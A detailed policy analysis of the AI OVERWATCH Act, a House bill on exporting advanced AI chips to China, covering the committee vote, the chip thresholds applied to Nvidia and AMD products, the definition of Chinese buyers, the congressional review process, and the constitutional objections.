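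Meeks also had no other bill that could pass. His own ban could not get a markup unless Mast scheduled one, and a measure that only Democrats supported could not have passed a Republican-majority committee. Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, also supported the bill after the amendment. She and Meeks later became cosponsors, according to *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) on FastDemocracy, a website that tracks legislation.

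### The debate and Amo's amendment

Mast told members that if the chips were only for war games on an Xbox, Nvidia's chief executive could sell as many as he liked to anyone. "But this is not about kids playing Halo on their televisions," he said (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). He argued that the chips would shape the future of warfare and that Congress should know what "the AI arms dealers" wanted to sell.

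Other Republicans spent part of the meeting defending their loyalty to Trump. In the days before the markup, conservative influencers had called the bill anti-Trump and even pro-China. Warren Davidson of Ohio answered that the bill carried out Trump's "offensive plan" to put American companies in front. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that supported the bill, had given committee Republicans a fact sheet with a similar argument, based on the provisions that would speed up exports to allies. Davidson's argument is reasonable for those provisions, but it does not fit the bill's cancellation of licences that Trump's own administration was about to issue.

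Darrell Issa, a California Republican, made the main criticism at the meeting, saying that the bill would begin to turn Congress into a regulator. "Let me assure you: Congress is not a good regulator," he said. Issa wanted Mast to revise the bill with the administration so that congressional review would not hold up the production of chips. He suggested moving the review from the end of the licensing process to the beginning.

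Issa's change would save time, because Congress could do its 30-day review while the departments were still considering the application. But Congress would have less to review. The bill requires BIS to send the licence conditions and an explanation of how they would keep the chips from military users, and BIS may not have settled either when an application arrives. A compromise might give Congress early notice of the application and a shorter review once the conditions were ready.

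Amo offered an amendment to add a "sense of Congress," a statement of opinion with no legal effect. The statement would have declared that the H200 was important and that selling it to China endangered US national security. Mast objected that it would "disregard" the bill's national security conditions on sales, and the committee rejected the amendment along party lines.

That vote was probably more about Trump than the chip. Mast himself opposed H200 sales, and many of the Republicans who voted against Amo's statement then voted for a bill that would cancel H200 licences. Amo's statement would have had them condemn a decision Trump had announced six weeks earlier, while the bill let them restrict the same sales without saying he had been wrong to allow them.

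### The roll call

The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present, which records attendance without taking a side. All three members who withheld their support were Republicans:

| Member | Vote | Reason given at the markup |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Barr, Kentucky | No | None; did not speak on the vote |
| Rich McCormick, Georgia | No | None; did not speak on the vote |
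| Darrell Issa, California | Present | Congress would become a regulator, and review could delay production |

Every Democrat who voted supported a bill written by a Republican chairman, at most a few hours after losing the vote on the H200. Barr and McCormick gave no explanation, so it is hard to know whether they objected to the policy or did not want to defy the White House.

On the same day, the committee voted 47 to 0 for a bill by James Moylan, the Republican delegate from Guam, that would require an annual report on China's AI capabilities. Judging by the totals, at least two members who voted on Moylan's bill did not vote on Mast's. Roll Call did not identify them, and they may have been out of the room.

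### What the vote changed

Moolenaar called the vote "a critical step toward protecting America's technological edge" in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026). The vote was critical to the bill's progress in the House because the only committee responsible for the bill had approved it. The next decision belonged to the Republican leaders who control the floor.

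In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's announcement, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), Mast said the bill "keeps America's advanced AI chips out of the hands of Chinese commie spies." If enacted, the committee text would do that only for restricted chips. BIS could still approve H200 sales to a Chinese company if the bureau certified that the buyer would not help the Chinese military and Congress did not stop the sale.

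The committee vote had no effect on exports. BIS did not have to tell Congress about new licences, and it could still relax its policy on Blackwell chips because the bill's ban had not become law.

Forty-two of the 45 members who took part voted yes, or 93 percent, far above the two thirds that the House requires to pass a bill under its fast procedure or to override a veto. The margin showed strong support in the committee, but it was a less reliable sign of what would happen next. The members deal with China regularly and were voting on their own chairman's bill, and Trump had not yet threatened to veto it. In the full House, other Republicans would have less reason to follow Mast and just as much reason to avoid a fight with the president.

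## Which chips the bill covers and which it bans

The AI OVERWATCH Act would divide data-centre chips into classes, mainly by their technical specifications. A chip with enough computing power or bandwidth would be a covered chip, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could license for China only after giving notice to Congress. A covered chip would also be a restricted chip if it exceeded much higher computing limits or reached the market after a cutoff date. BIS would have to refuse every licence for a restricted chip.

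The limits given here come from the amendment to the defence bill that Mast offered in June 2026, not from the committee text of January 21. Khawam says the committee text has the same two classes and cutoff date but does not give its limits. The limits for covered chips are the same in the introduced text and the June amendment, so the committee text very probably had them too. It is less certain that the committee text had the same limits for restricted chips, because the introduced text had no such class.

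### Total processing performance

The bill takes its two measures of computing from classification 3A090, the entry for advanced chips on BIS's list of controlled products, and fixes them as they stood on January 1, 2026. The technical notes to that entry, in the Federal Register (2025), define the first measure:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is a chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (A × B + C), and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Chipmakers count each one as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, the formula's results for each unit are added together.

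The formula includes bit length because AI chips can usually do about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers. BIS gives the example of a chip that reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion 8-bit or 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If a chip's result differs between bit lengths, the highest result counts.

Under the technical notes, the formula uses a chip's speed without sparsity, a feature that lets many AI chips skip some of the zeros in a neural network. Manufacturers often advertise the speed with sparsity switched on, which can be twice as high.

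Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200 with sparsity, or 1,979 trillion without. That is 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates, so the calculation is:

2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

### Performance density

The second measure relates a chip's computing power to its size:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ applicable die area

A die is a single piece of silicon, and one chip may contain several. The applicable area, in square millimetres, includes every logic die whose transistors are "non-planar," meaning they rise above the surface of the silicon, as in almost all advanced processors. The H200 has one such die of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or about 19.4.

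Without a density limit, a company could sell many small, advanced chips that each stayed under the total performance limit, and the buyer could link them together. Low-density chips need more silicon for the same work, so building a large system from them is more expensive.

Designers can also lower the density by leaving part of a die unused. Nvidia gave the H20 about 85 percent less computing power than the H100 but kept the same 814-square-millimetre die, which gives a density of 2.9. The same computing power on a 400-square-millimetre die would give a density of 5.9, well above the bill's lower limits.

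Whether the bill bans AMD's MI325X could depend on which dies BIS counts. The chip has eight computing dies of about 115 square millimetres each, stacked on four dies of about 370 square millimetres each that handle memory and communication. These areas are third-party estimates. All twelve dies have non-planar transistors, so the applicable area is about 2,400 square millimetres and the density is about 9. If BIS counted only the computing dies, the density would be about 23, above the bill's limit of 21 for restricted chips.

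### The limits for each class

Under the June amendment, a data-centre chip is covered if it meets any one of these tests:

- total processing performance of 4,800 or more;
- total processing performance of 2,400 or more and performance density of 1.6 or more;
- total processing performance of 1,600 or more and performance density of 3.2 or more;
- memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second or more, interconnect bandwidth of 1,100 or more, or a combined total of 1,700 or more.

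A covered chip is also restricted if it meets any one of these:

- total processing performance of 21,000 or more;
- total processing performance of 1,600 or more and performance density of 21 or more;
- a first marketing date after January 1, 2026, together with any of the three computing tests for a covered chip.

The bill's three computing tests for covered chips match the minimum thresholds for classification 3A090, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS divides those chips into two groups with different licensing rules, partly by whether their density reaches 5.92, but the bill treats both groups alike. The bill also adds the bandwidth test, which 3A090 does not apply to processors.

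The amendment does not define memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, but the January BIS rule does. Under that rule, memory bandwidth covers all traffic between a chip and its working memory, including memory in the same package. Interconnect bandwidth is the rate of traffic in both directions over all the chip's outside connections, excluding links to other chips in the same package. BIS would probably apply the same definitions under the bill, though the amendment does not require it to.

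### How the tests apply to real chips

The table applies the June amendment's tests to seven real chips and one hypothetical chip. The speeds and bandwidths come from the manufacturers' specifications, except the L20's, which come from sellers' listings. The total for Intel's processor is calculated from its published design, and the B200's density is based on an outside estimate of its die area.

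| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Class under the bill |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 4,000 | Covered |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Covered |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | about 9 | 6,000 | Covered |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | about 22 | 8,000 | Restricted |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 6,704 | 8.9 | 1,792 | Neither |
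| Intel Xeon 6980P (central processor) | 4,200 or more | not calculated | 845 | Neither |
| Nvidia L20 (small data-centre chip) | 1,912 | 3.1 | 864 | Probably neither |
| Hypothetical 2027 chip with the H200's specifications | 15,832 | 19.4 | 4,800 | Restricted |

The H20 narrowly misses the second computing test. It performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, and would need 300 trillion to reach a total of 2,400. Its density is also just too low for the third test. But its memory bandwidth is almost three times the limit, so it is still a covered chip. Khawam wrote more cautiously that the memory test "may still capture" the H20. On Nvidia's published figures it clearly does, unless BIS defined memory bandwidth in some unusual way. The computing tests don't measure the fast memory that makes the H20 useful for inference.

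The H200's total processing performance is 25 percent below the limit of 21,000, but its performance density is only 7 percent below the limit of 21. If Nvidia made the same die about 8 percent faster, the bill would restrict the chip. AMD's MI325X is well below the density limit but only 81, or 0.4 percent, below the limit on total processing performance.

The bill's limit of 21,000 matches the computing ceiling in the January rule, so it permits the H200 and MI325X, which BIS had just made easier to license. The B200 exceeds the limit by more than 70 percent and would be banned even if the estimate of its density were wrong.

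### The cutoff date

The hypothetical chip has the same specifications as the H200 and differs only in its date. BIS could license the H200 after notifying Congress but would have to refuse the newer chip. Nvidia could no longer design a new chip with a total of 20,900, just under the higher limit, and sell it to China.

A new chip with exactly the H20's specifications would not be banned. The cutoff applies only to chips that meet one of the computing tests, and the H20 meets none of them. BIS would have to notify Congress about the new chip because of its memory bandwidth, but could then license it. Nvidia would still have a reason to build chips for China with modest computing power and very fast memory.

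Over time, the cutoff would turn the bill from a system of congressional review into something closer to a ban. Chipmakers usually replace their leading data-centre products within a year or two. As the H200 and other older chips go out of production, most of their successors would be restricted, and Congress would have fewer sales to review. BIS could change the limits, but only after a long delay and under several conditions.

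The June amendment does not define "first marketed for sale." If a company advertised a chip in December 2025 and first delivered it in March 2026, the chip would most naturally count as an older product, because marketing began before the cutoff. Revised products are harder to judge. If Nvidia gave the H200 more memory in 2027 and kept the name, BIS would have to decide whether that was a new chip. Treating it as new would ban it, while treating it as old would let manufacturers keep improving older products under the looser restrictions.

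### Chips that are not for data centres

The bill leaves out any chip or product that is "not designed or marketed for use in a data center." For example, the RTX 5090 has a total of 6,704, well over the first limit for a covered chip, but the bill does not apply to it because Nvidia designed the card for gaming and creative work on personal computers.

This exclusion is broader than the one in the existing rules. Classification 3A090 excludes a non-data-centre chip only if its total is below 4,800. The RTX 5090 is above that, so it remains controlled under 3A090, although exporters may be able to use exceptions instead of applying for a licence. The bill would leave those controls in place and would not add a ban or a requirement to notify Congress.

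Gaming and data-centre products can contain the same chip. Nvidia uses its GB202 design in both the RTX 5090, a gaming card, and the server edition of its RTX PRO 6000, which it markets for data centres. The bill would cover the server card but not the gaming card. This distinction is workable for finished products but harder to apply to the bare GB202 chip, which Nvidia designed for both uses.

A Chinese company could also buy RTX 5090s and put them in its own servers. The exclusion depends on what the card was designed and marketed for, so the buyer's plans would not make the card a covered chip. The amendment also does not specify whose marketing counts. If a reseller in Shenzhen advertised the cards for data centres, BIS might argue that they no longer qualified for the exclusion, while Nvidia could reply that it had never sold them for data centres.

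The exclusion still makes practical sense. Without it, Congress would get notices about shipments of gaming hardware, and new gaming cards could face an outright ban. The RTX 5090 is also a poor substitute for an H200 in training large models, because it has 32 gigabytes of memory to the H200's 141 and lacks Nvidia's fast links between chips. It is more useful for running smaller models.

### Central processors

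A separate exclusion covers central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run a computer's operating system and most of its software. The introduced text lacked this exclusion, and some CPUs would have met its tests.

One example is Intel's Xeon 6980P, which has 128 cores, each able to perform 2,048 8-bit operations per clock cycle. At its base speed of 2 billion cycles per second, its total processing performance is about 4,200. This passes 4,800 if all the cores run about 15 percent faster, which is within the chip's normal range. The combined bandwidth of its memory and outside connections also exceeds 1,700 gigabytes per second. The Xeon is designed for data centres, so the data-centre exclusion would not apply to it.

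The CPU exclusion does not apply to graphics processors "or similar products." BIS already counts a wide range of chips under 3A090. Its examples include tensor processing units (processors designed for neural networks) and custom chips built for a single purpose, but not CPUs. A custom AI chip from Google or Amazon would therefore probably count as a similar product, even though neither company calls its chips graphics processors.

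AMD's MI300A, which puts 24 CPU cores and a large graphics processor in one package, is a harder case. AMD could cite the CPU cores to argue that the bill doesn't cover the chip, but the graphics processor provides nearly all of the computing power that the bill measures. BIS would have good reason to treat the chip as covered, because otherwise a manufacturer could avoid the bill by adding a few CPU cores to an AI chip.

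### Chips that are "substantially similar"

A chip can also be covered without meeting any of the numerical tests. The definition includes anything BIS classifies under 3A090 or 4A090, the entry for computers containing such chips, and anything "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to those products.

BIS classifies some products with encryption features under 5A002, an information security entry on the control list, even when they contain an advanced AI chip. It labels these products 5A002.z. The bill names 5A002.z, so a manufacturer would still be subject to the requirement of notice to Congress if its AI server were listed as an encryption product.

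The general phrase could reach much further. Nvidia's L20, a data-centre chip for the Chinese market, has a total of 1,912 and a density of 3.1, just under the limit of 3.2. Its bandwidth is well below the limits. But it uses the same die design as the L40S, which has a total of 5,864, and runs much of the same software. BIS could call the two chips substantially similar because they share a design, or decide they are not because the L20 has only a third of the computing power.

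The second answer is more convincing. If a shared design were enough, the numerical limits would have little effect, since manufacturers often make several products from one die. A narrower reading would still let BIS deal with a chip whose published specifications understated what it could do, such as one a buyer could speed up with a software change. But the amendment does not give a test for similarity, so exporters could not be sure which reading BIS would adopt.

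A chip must meet one of the computing tests to count as restricted, so similarity alone could lead to notice and congressional review but not to an automatic ban.

The reference to 3A090 may also cover high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. 3A090 includes this memory, so it could count as a covered chip when shipped separately to China. However, the amendment elsewhere calls high-bandwidth memory a "subcomponent" of covered chips, which suggests that its drafters were thinking of processors. The literal wording favours including the memory if BIS regards it as designed for data centres.

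### Which buyers count as Chinese

The bill's requirements apply when a covered or restricted chip goes to a company that is located or headquartered in a country of concern, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered there. BIS already uses similar language about parent companies in the January rule.

The bill lists China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. The secretary of state could add another country by publishing a notice, but only if it was on BIS's list of countries under US arms embargoes on January 1, 2026. That list included Belarus and Venezuela. The secretary could not use this power to add a country embargoed later.

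The parent-company condition stops companies from avoiding the notification requirement by ordering through a foreign subsidiary. If ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary ordered H200s for a data centre in Malaysia, BIS would have to notify Congress because ByteDance has its headquarters in Beijing, even though it is registered in the Cayman Islands. BIS would also have to notify Congress if an American carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary ordered the chips, because the subsidiary is in China.

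The amendment does not define "headquartered," so it is unclear how it would treat an AI company that starts in Beijing, moves its headquarters to Singapore and keeps most of its engineers in China. If BIS went by the registered head office, the company could buy chips for a data centre in Malaysia without notice to Congress. The company might still count as Chinese if BIS looked instead at where its senior managers worked and made their decisions. That test is harder to evade, but BIS would have to investigate how the company is run.

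Joint ventures raise a similar problem. A data-centre company in Riyadh owned equally by a Chinese firm and a Saudi firm may have no single ultimate parent, and the amendment sets no ownership percentage for deciding such cases. It does set one for a trusted United States person, which may be no more than 10 percent owned by entities based mainly in countries of concern. A court could infer from this that the drafters deliberately left out an ownership limit for buyers.

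The buyer test is also limited to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so an ordinary sale to a Chinese-owned data centre in Virginia would not require notice. A sale to an independent Malaysian cloud company would not require notice merely because the company planned to rent the chips to customers in China. In both cases, a Chinese company could use chips that BIS would have to refuse to let it receive abroad.

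## How Congress would review and block a licence

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 50,000 H200s to a cloud company in Shanghai for about $1.25 billion to $1.5 billion. The H200 is a covered chip, so under the AI OVERWATCH Act the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could license the sale only after sending the details to Congress and waiting at least 30 days. During that time, Congress could pass a joint resolution forbidding the sale. The steps below follow Congress's text of the amendment that Mast offered to the defence bill in June 2026, and assume that the bill's temporary freeze on new licences is over.

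Nvidia would apply to BIS as it does now. BIS could not approve sales to many Chinese buyers at once, because the amendment forbids general licences. BIS would also have to settle the terms of the licence before notifying Congress, because the notice must include the proposed licence and all its conditions. The existing review can take 90 days, so the whole process could take 120 days, including 30 for Congress's review.

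### The certifications

BIS would send the notice to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. The notice would name the buyer, give the number of chips and their specifications, and assess how the sale would affect American leadership in AI models, cloud services and chips. The Director of National Intelligence could add a separate assessment. BIS would also have to certify, and send its analysis to show, that:

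- the sale has "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" to ensure that the buyer does not support the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern;
- the sale will not harm the US defence industrial base, including American buyers' access to covered chips and to parts such as high-bandwidth memory;
- the sale will not harm American technology leadership or the US advantage over China in total installed computing power;
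- the sale will not harm US national security.

The amendment's certification on military use is much stricter than the one in the January rule, under which the exporter certifies that no military user will receive the chips. The amendment would require BIS to certify that the US government has "no information indicating" that the buyer has ever supported the Chinese military, even indirectly or through work unrelated to the chips.

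The Defense Department's list of Chinese military companies looks like that kind of information. On a plain reading, BIS could not make the certification for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu or BYD, which together had approval for 272,000 chips by May 2026. For these four companies the bill would come closer to a ban, although the House Foreign Affairs Committee described it as putting important security requirements from the January rule into law.

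The imaginary Shanghai company is not on the list, but BIS would still have to explain how the licence conditions dealt with China's policy of "military-civil fusion" and its National Intelligence Law of 2017. The policy encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, and the law requires organisations to support intelligence work. That would be difficult, because an American licence cannot release a Chinese company from Chinese law. But the amendment asks only for "details," so BIS could meet the requirement with a weak explanation.

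The amendment's supply requirement is easier to meet than the one in the bill Mast first introduced. That bill would have required BIS to certify that there was enough of every major component to meet all American demand. BIS could not honestly certify that while buyers are waiting for high-bandwidth memory. The amendment's June wording requires only that the sale itself not harm American supply.

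The certification on computing power is hard to make if BIS takes the words literally. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has installed the equivalent of 10 million H200s and China 1 million. Adding 50,000 to the Chinese total would cut the American lead from 10 to 1 to about 9.5 to 1. China's total would probably rise even if the Shanghai company would otherwise have used Huawei chips, as BIS might argue, because Chinese factories cannot meet demand and another Chinese company would probably take those chips.

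BIS could more plausibly argue that a single sale was too small to matter. The amendment requires a certification for each licence, but not for the combined effect of several. By May 2026, BIS had approved 21 applications averaging about 42,000 chips each, or almost 880,000 in all. Under the amendment, it might have certified every one of them on that ground.

A doubtful certification would be difficult to challenge in court. The 2018 export control act, to which the bill would add this section, excludes decisions made under it from the usual law on judicial review of federal agencies. An administration willing to interpret the certification requirements loosely could therefore certify many sales, and Congress would have to respond by political means or by passing a joint resolution.

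### The calendar for a joint resolution

BIS could not issue the licence until 30 days after the committees received the certification. Under the amendment, a joint resolution would stop the licence only if it became law before the thirtieth day. After both chambers passed the resolution, the president would have to sign it or let it become law without a signature, or Congress would have to override a veto.

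The Constitution gives the president ten days to act on a measure, not counting Sundays. If the committees received the certification on a Monday and the president used all of that time before issuing a veto, the calendar would look like this:

| Day | Weekday | Event |
|---:|---|---|
| 0 | Monday | Both committees receive the certification |
| 15 | Tuesday | Last day to send the president a resolution and keep two weekdays for an override |
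| 26 | Saturday | The president's tenth day, not counting Sundays |
| 28–29 | Monday and Tuesday | Both chambers vote on an override |
| 30 | Wednesday | BIS may issue the licence |

The House and the Senate would have about two weeks to read the notice, draft a resolution and pass it in identical form. If the resolution reached the president after day 17, the president could let the deadline pass without signing or vetoing it.

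If every member votes, overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. The president could therefore keep Congress from blocking the sale with the support of 146 representatives or 34 senators.

Congress would still have power over the chips after missing the deadline. Kerr (2024) points out in *Arms Sales*, a Congressional Research Service report, that Congress can pass a law to block or change a weapons sale at any time before delivery. It could do the same for chips, because a joint resolution is a law and can itself forbid an export. But BIS could issue the licence on day 30, and Nvidia might ship the chips before Congress had passed the resolution.

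The amendment also limits the licence details that a resolution may include to the buyer, the number of chips and their specifications. This keeps prices and other commercial terms private, but it would make the buyer's name public. Since the amendment does not require BIS to publish its notices, the public might first learn of a sale when a member introduced a resolution against it.

### Two problems in the June text

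Congress is usually away in August, and the amendment tries to allow for that. If BIS sends a notice between July 10 and September 7, it must wait 60 days before approving the licence. However, the extension changes only the paragraph on BIS's notice. A separate paragraph still gives Congress 30 days for a joint resolution.

If the committees received a certification on July 20, BIS could not approve the licence until September 18. But Congress would have to enact a resolution before August 19, while most members were at home. They could return in September with more than a week left in BIS's waiting period, but after their own deadline had passed.

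This is probably a drafting mistake. Khawam describes the committee text as letting Congress act during the longer summer period, and a longer period has no other obvious purpose. Congress could fix this by applying the 60 days to the paragraph on joint resolutions as well. The amendment doesn't help with notices sent during other recesses. A notice sent in mid-December of an election year would start a 30-day period that ran past the end of that Congress, and any pending resolution would lapse on January 3.

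The other problem, which affects notices all year, is that the June amendment omits the introduced text's special procedures for bringing a resolution to a vote quickly. For the Senate, the introduced text borrowed the rules that a 1976 law set for arms sales. Those rules let a senator move to take a resolution away from a committee that has not acted after ten days. They also limit debate, so opponents cannot delay the resolution indefinitely and a simple majority can pass it.

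Under the introduced text, a motion to consider a resolution in the House would have been "highly privileged," meaning it could go ahead of most other business, but only after the committee had approved the resolution. A chairman who supported the sale could still have kept the resolution in committee.

Without these procedures, party leaders would largely decide whether either chamber voted in time. The Senate Banking Committee could set a resolution aside, and opponents in the Senate could force its supporters to find 60 votes to end debate. Even with 60 votes, ending debate can take about a week, half the time available if the president uses the full ten days. Leaders of both chambers could agree on a faster schedule for a resolution, but a minority that objected to a sale could not force a vote.

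### Fifty years of arms-sales review

Supporters of the bill compare chip exports to arms sales. According to FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), the bill would use the same oversight that Congress has applied to arms sales since 1976. In June, the group published a coalition letter that, by its own summary, asked Congress to treat exports of advanced AI chips "as foreign military sales" (FDD Action, 2026).

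That label is slightly off. In a foreign military sale, the US government sells weapons to another government. Nvidia would be selling directly to a foreign buyer under a licence, which is closer to what arms law calls a direct commercial sale. The Arms Export Control Act provides for notice to Congress in both cases, but its process differs from the June amendment in several ways:

| Feature | Arms Export Control Act | June amendment |
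|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | 30 days; 15 for NATO members and some other allies | 30 days; 60 for summer notices |
| Minimum size of sale | Yes, depending on the buyer and type of sale | None |
| Special procedures for a quick vote | Yes | None |
| Emergency waiver | Yes | None |
| Early informal notice | By custom | None |

Without a minimum order size, BIS would have to notify Congress about a licence for even a single H200. BIS expected the January rule to bring in 100 more applications a year. If it decided to approve them all, the committees would receive about two notices a week, each with four certifications and the analysis behind them. A threshold of a few hundred chips would spare the committees the smallest cases, though companies might then split their orders to stay below it.

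The bill is stricter than arms law because it has no emergency waiver that would let the administration avoid the 30-day wait. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president can skip the review by declaring that an emergency requires an immediate transfer, as the Stimson Center's *Emergency Declaration for Arms Transfers to Israel* explains. In March 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio used this power for more than $23 billion of weapons for the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Jordan. The Standing's *State Department declares wartime emergency to bypass Congress* (2026) counted 11 arms packages, some of which Congress was still reviewing and others that the department had never formally submitted.

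Congress has never blocked an arms sale by passing a resolution of disapproval. Khawam puts the number of attempts at about 300. The Congressional Research Service's *Joint Resolutions of Disapproval Under the Arms Export Control Act* counted 274 since 1974, of which 102 were joint resolutions. The other 172 were concurrent resolutions, which need approval from both chambers but not the president's signature.

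In 1986, both chambers of Congress passed a resolution to block a sale of missiles to Saudi Arabia, and President Ronald Reagan vetoed it. The Senate voted 66 to 34 to override the veto, one vote short of the 67 it needed, and the sale went ahead. But Reagan had already dropped Stinger anti-aircraft missiles from the package to win votes, so Congress changed what Saudi Arabia received even though its resolution failed.

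In 2019, during his first term, Trump vetoed three resolutions of this kind, which concerned sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes, according to Legis1, a website that covers Congress. Most resolutions never get that far. In March 2026, for example, the Senate sent a new resolution against arms for the United Arab Emirates to its Foreign Relations Committee, and LegiScan's *Legislative Research* records no later step.

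### The objection from presidential power

Opponents argue that Congress would be taking over decisions that belong to the president. David Sacks endorsed that objection on social media, but the administration had taken no public position by mid-July, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a press report posted by the Office of Senator Jim Banks.

In Townhall's *Trump's America First Dealmaking on AI Export Controls* (2026), political analyst Sam Raus argues that the bill would replace the president's judgement with rigid rules, so Congress would go beyond oversight and take over the decision itself. He reasons that export controls are a core tool of foreign policy and national security, where the Constitution gives the executive broad authority.

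Export controls are a tool of foreign policy, as the dispute over the H200 has shown, and the president has constitutional powers in this area, including command of the armed forces and the conduct of diplomacy. But Raus's conclusion also depends on the premise that only the president may decide which goods Americans can export. Yet Article I gives Congress the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations," and selling chips to a company in Shanghai is foreign commerce.

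Khawam's reply relies on that clause. Presidents control exports under powers that Congress has delegated, so Congress can attach conditions to those powers or take some of them back. It did so in the defence bill for 1999, after concerns that technology was reaching China, when it reclassified commercial satellites as defence articles and moved control of them from the Commerce Department to the State Department. This is a close precedent for the chip bill because Congress was reversing a president's decision to loosen controls on high technology.

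The Supreme Court has recognised some presidential powers over foreign affairs that Congress cannot override. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), it held that only the president can formally recognise a foreign government and struck down part of a law that interfered with that power. The Court did not extend the ruling to foreign affairs in general. Blocking a licence for Nvidia would not determine which government the United States recognises or direct the use of troops.

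The objection is somewhat stronger if a sale is part of a wider agreement. If Trump promised H200s to China's president, Xi Jinping, in return for a concession, Congress could disrupt the deal by forbidding the export. Yet presidents also negotiate trade agreements that require changes in American law, which they cannot make alone. Needing congressional support may weaken a president's negotiating position, but that is an argument about whether the bill is wise.

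The White House has made a narrower constitutional argument that could matter more in practice. The previous year's defence bill included provisions that require notice to Congress before certain military or diplomatic actions. The White House's *Statement by the President* (2025), issued when Trump signed the bill, interpreted them as applying only when advance notice was "feasible and consistent with the President's constitutional authorities."

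The administration took a similar position in July 2026 on a House proposal to require plans and analysis 60 days before any change to the military's regional commands. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) said this would infringe on the president's role as commander in chief. Neither document mentions AI chips, and both concern decisions much closer to military command than a commercial licence is. But they show that the administration is ready to treat some duties to notify Congress as optional.

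The signing statement also asserted a right to withhold national security information and internal deliberations from Congress. The chip bill would require BIS to hand over both the analysis behind its certifications and any separate assessment by the Director of National Intelligence. BIS might send the certifications without the analysis and claim that the 30 days had begun. The wording would give BIS some support, because the amendment starts the 30 days when the committees receive "the certification." The committees could reply that a certification without the required analysis was incomplete, but they would have little time to win that argument before BIS issued the licence.

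### Why the bill uses a joint resolution

Congress cannot use the easier method of blocking sales by a vote of one chamber, because the Supreme Court ruled it out in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired, and an immigration judge allowed him to remain. The law then let either chamber cancel such a decision, and the House cancelled Chadha's in 1975 without a Senate vote or the president's approval.

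The Court held that the House had in effect made law, because its vote changed Chadha's legal rights. The Constitution requires both chambers to pass a law and present it to the president, and the House's vote met neither requirement. Congress had put similar powers, called legislative vetoes, into many other laws, and the decision made those vetoes unenforceable.

The arms-sales law also had a legislative veto. Until 1986, it let Congress stop a sale with a concurrent resolution, which the president could not veto. This met the requirement that both chambers agree, but not the requirement to present the measure to the president. After *Chadha*, Congress changed the law to require a joint resolution. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Legislative Procedures Enacted in Law* still separates review laws that use measures requiring the president's signature from those that rely on simple or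 concurrent resolutions.

Mast's bill avoids the defect the Supreme Court found in *Chadha* because a joint resolution must pass both chambers and go to the president, as a bill does. The 30-day wait does not create the same problem, because the bill itself would require it for every licence for a covered chip, whether or not any member objects. In *Chadha*, the Court distinguished laws that require officials to report to Congress and wait from laws that let one chamber overrule them.

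Requiring a joint resolution makes the review constitutional but weak. If every member voted, 218 representatives and 51 senators could stop a sale by concurrent resolution. The president can veto a joint resolution, and overriding that veto would take 290 representatives and 67 senators. The bill's drafters could not restore the lower threshold without repeating the mistake that the Court identified.

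### Whether review can work without cooperation

Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, argues that Congress has most of its influence over arms sales before the formal vote. Since 1976, the State Department has told the relevant committees about major sales before sending the formal notice, usually giving them 20 to 40 days under the current system. Committee staff can ask for classified briefings and raise concerns. If a chairman or senior member of the minority places a "hold," the department generally delays the formal notice while the two sides negotiate.

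Both sides have had reasons to respect this custom. The administration avoids a public fight that might embarrass a foreign partner, and it lowers the risk that Congress will pass stricter laws. Members get answers without having to win a vote against the president. But a hold has no legal force, and Congress could hardly make holds binding after *Chadha*, because that would let a single committee block a sale.

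Khawam doubts that the custom would carry over to chips, because the bill is meant to restrain an administration that opposes its purpose. Recent arms sales support his view. In February 2025 the Trump administration formally notified Congress of $8 billion in weapons for Israel despite a committee hold. It also defied a hold on arms for the United Arab Emirates, according to the Stimson Center's *Eroding What's Left of Congressional Arms Transfer Oversight*. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat who supported Mast's bill in committee, had placed that hold. BIS has never followed the custom, so it has even less reason to honour it than the State Department, which set it aside after fifty years.

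Khawam may still understate what formal review could do. BIS could not waive the 30-day wait, so the committees would learn about every licence for a covered chip before approval. In 2026, by contrast, Mast published the licence records on November 19, six months after the last approvals in them. Members who know of a planned sale can question officials in public, and senators can delay the president's nominees. Nvidia would also have reason to talk to Congress early, since an unexpected fight could delay a billion-dollar order.

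Those pressures would work best on a sale that the administration was only moderately keen to make, and much less well if the president had personally promised the chips to China. The committees would receive the notices in private and decide whether to make them public, and a chairman who agreed with the president might do nothing.

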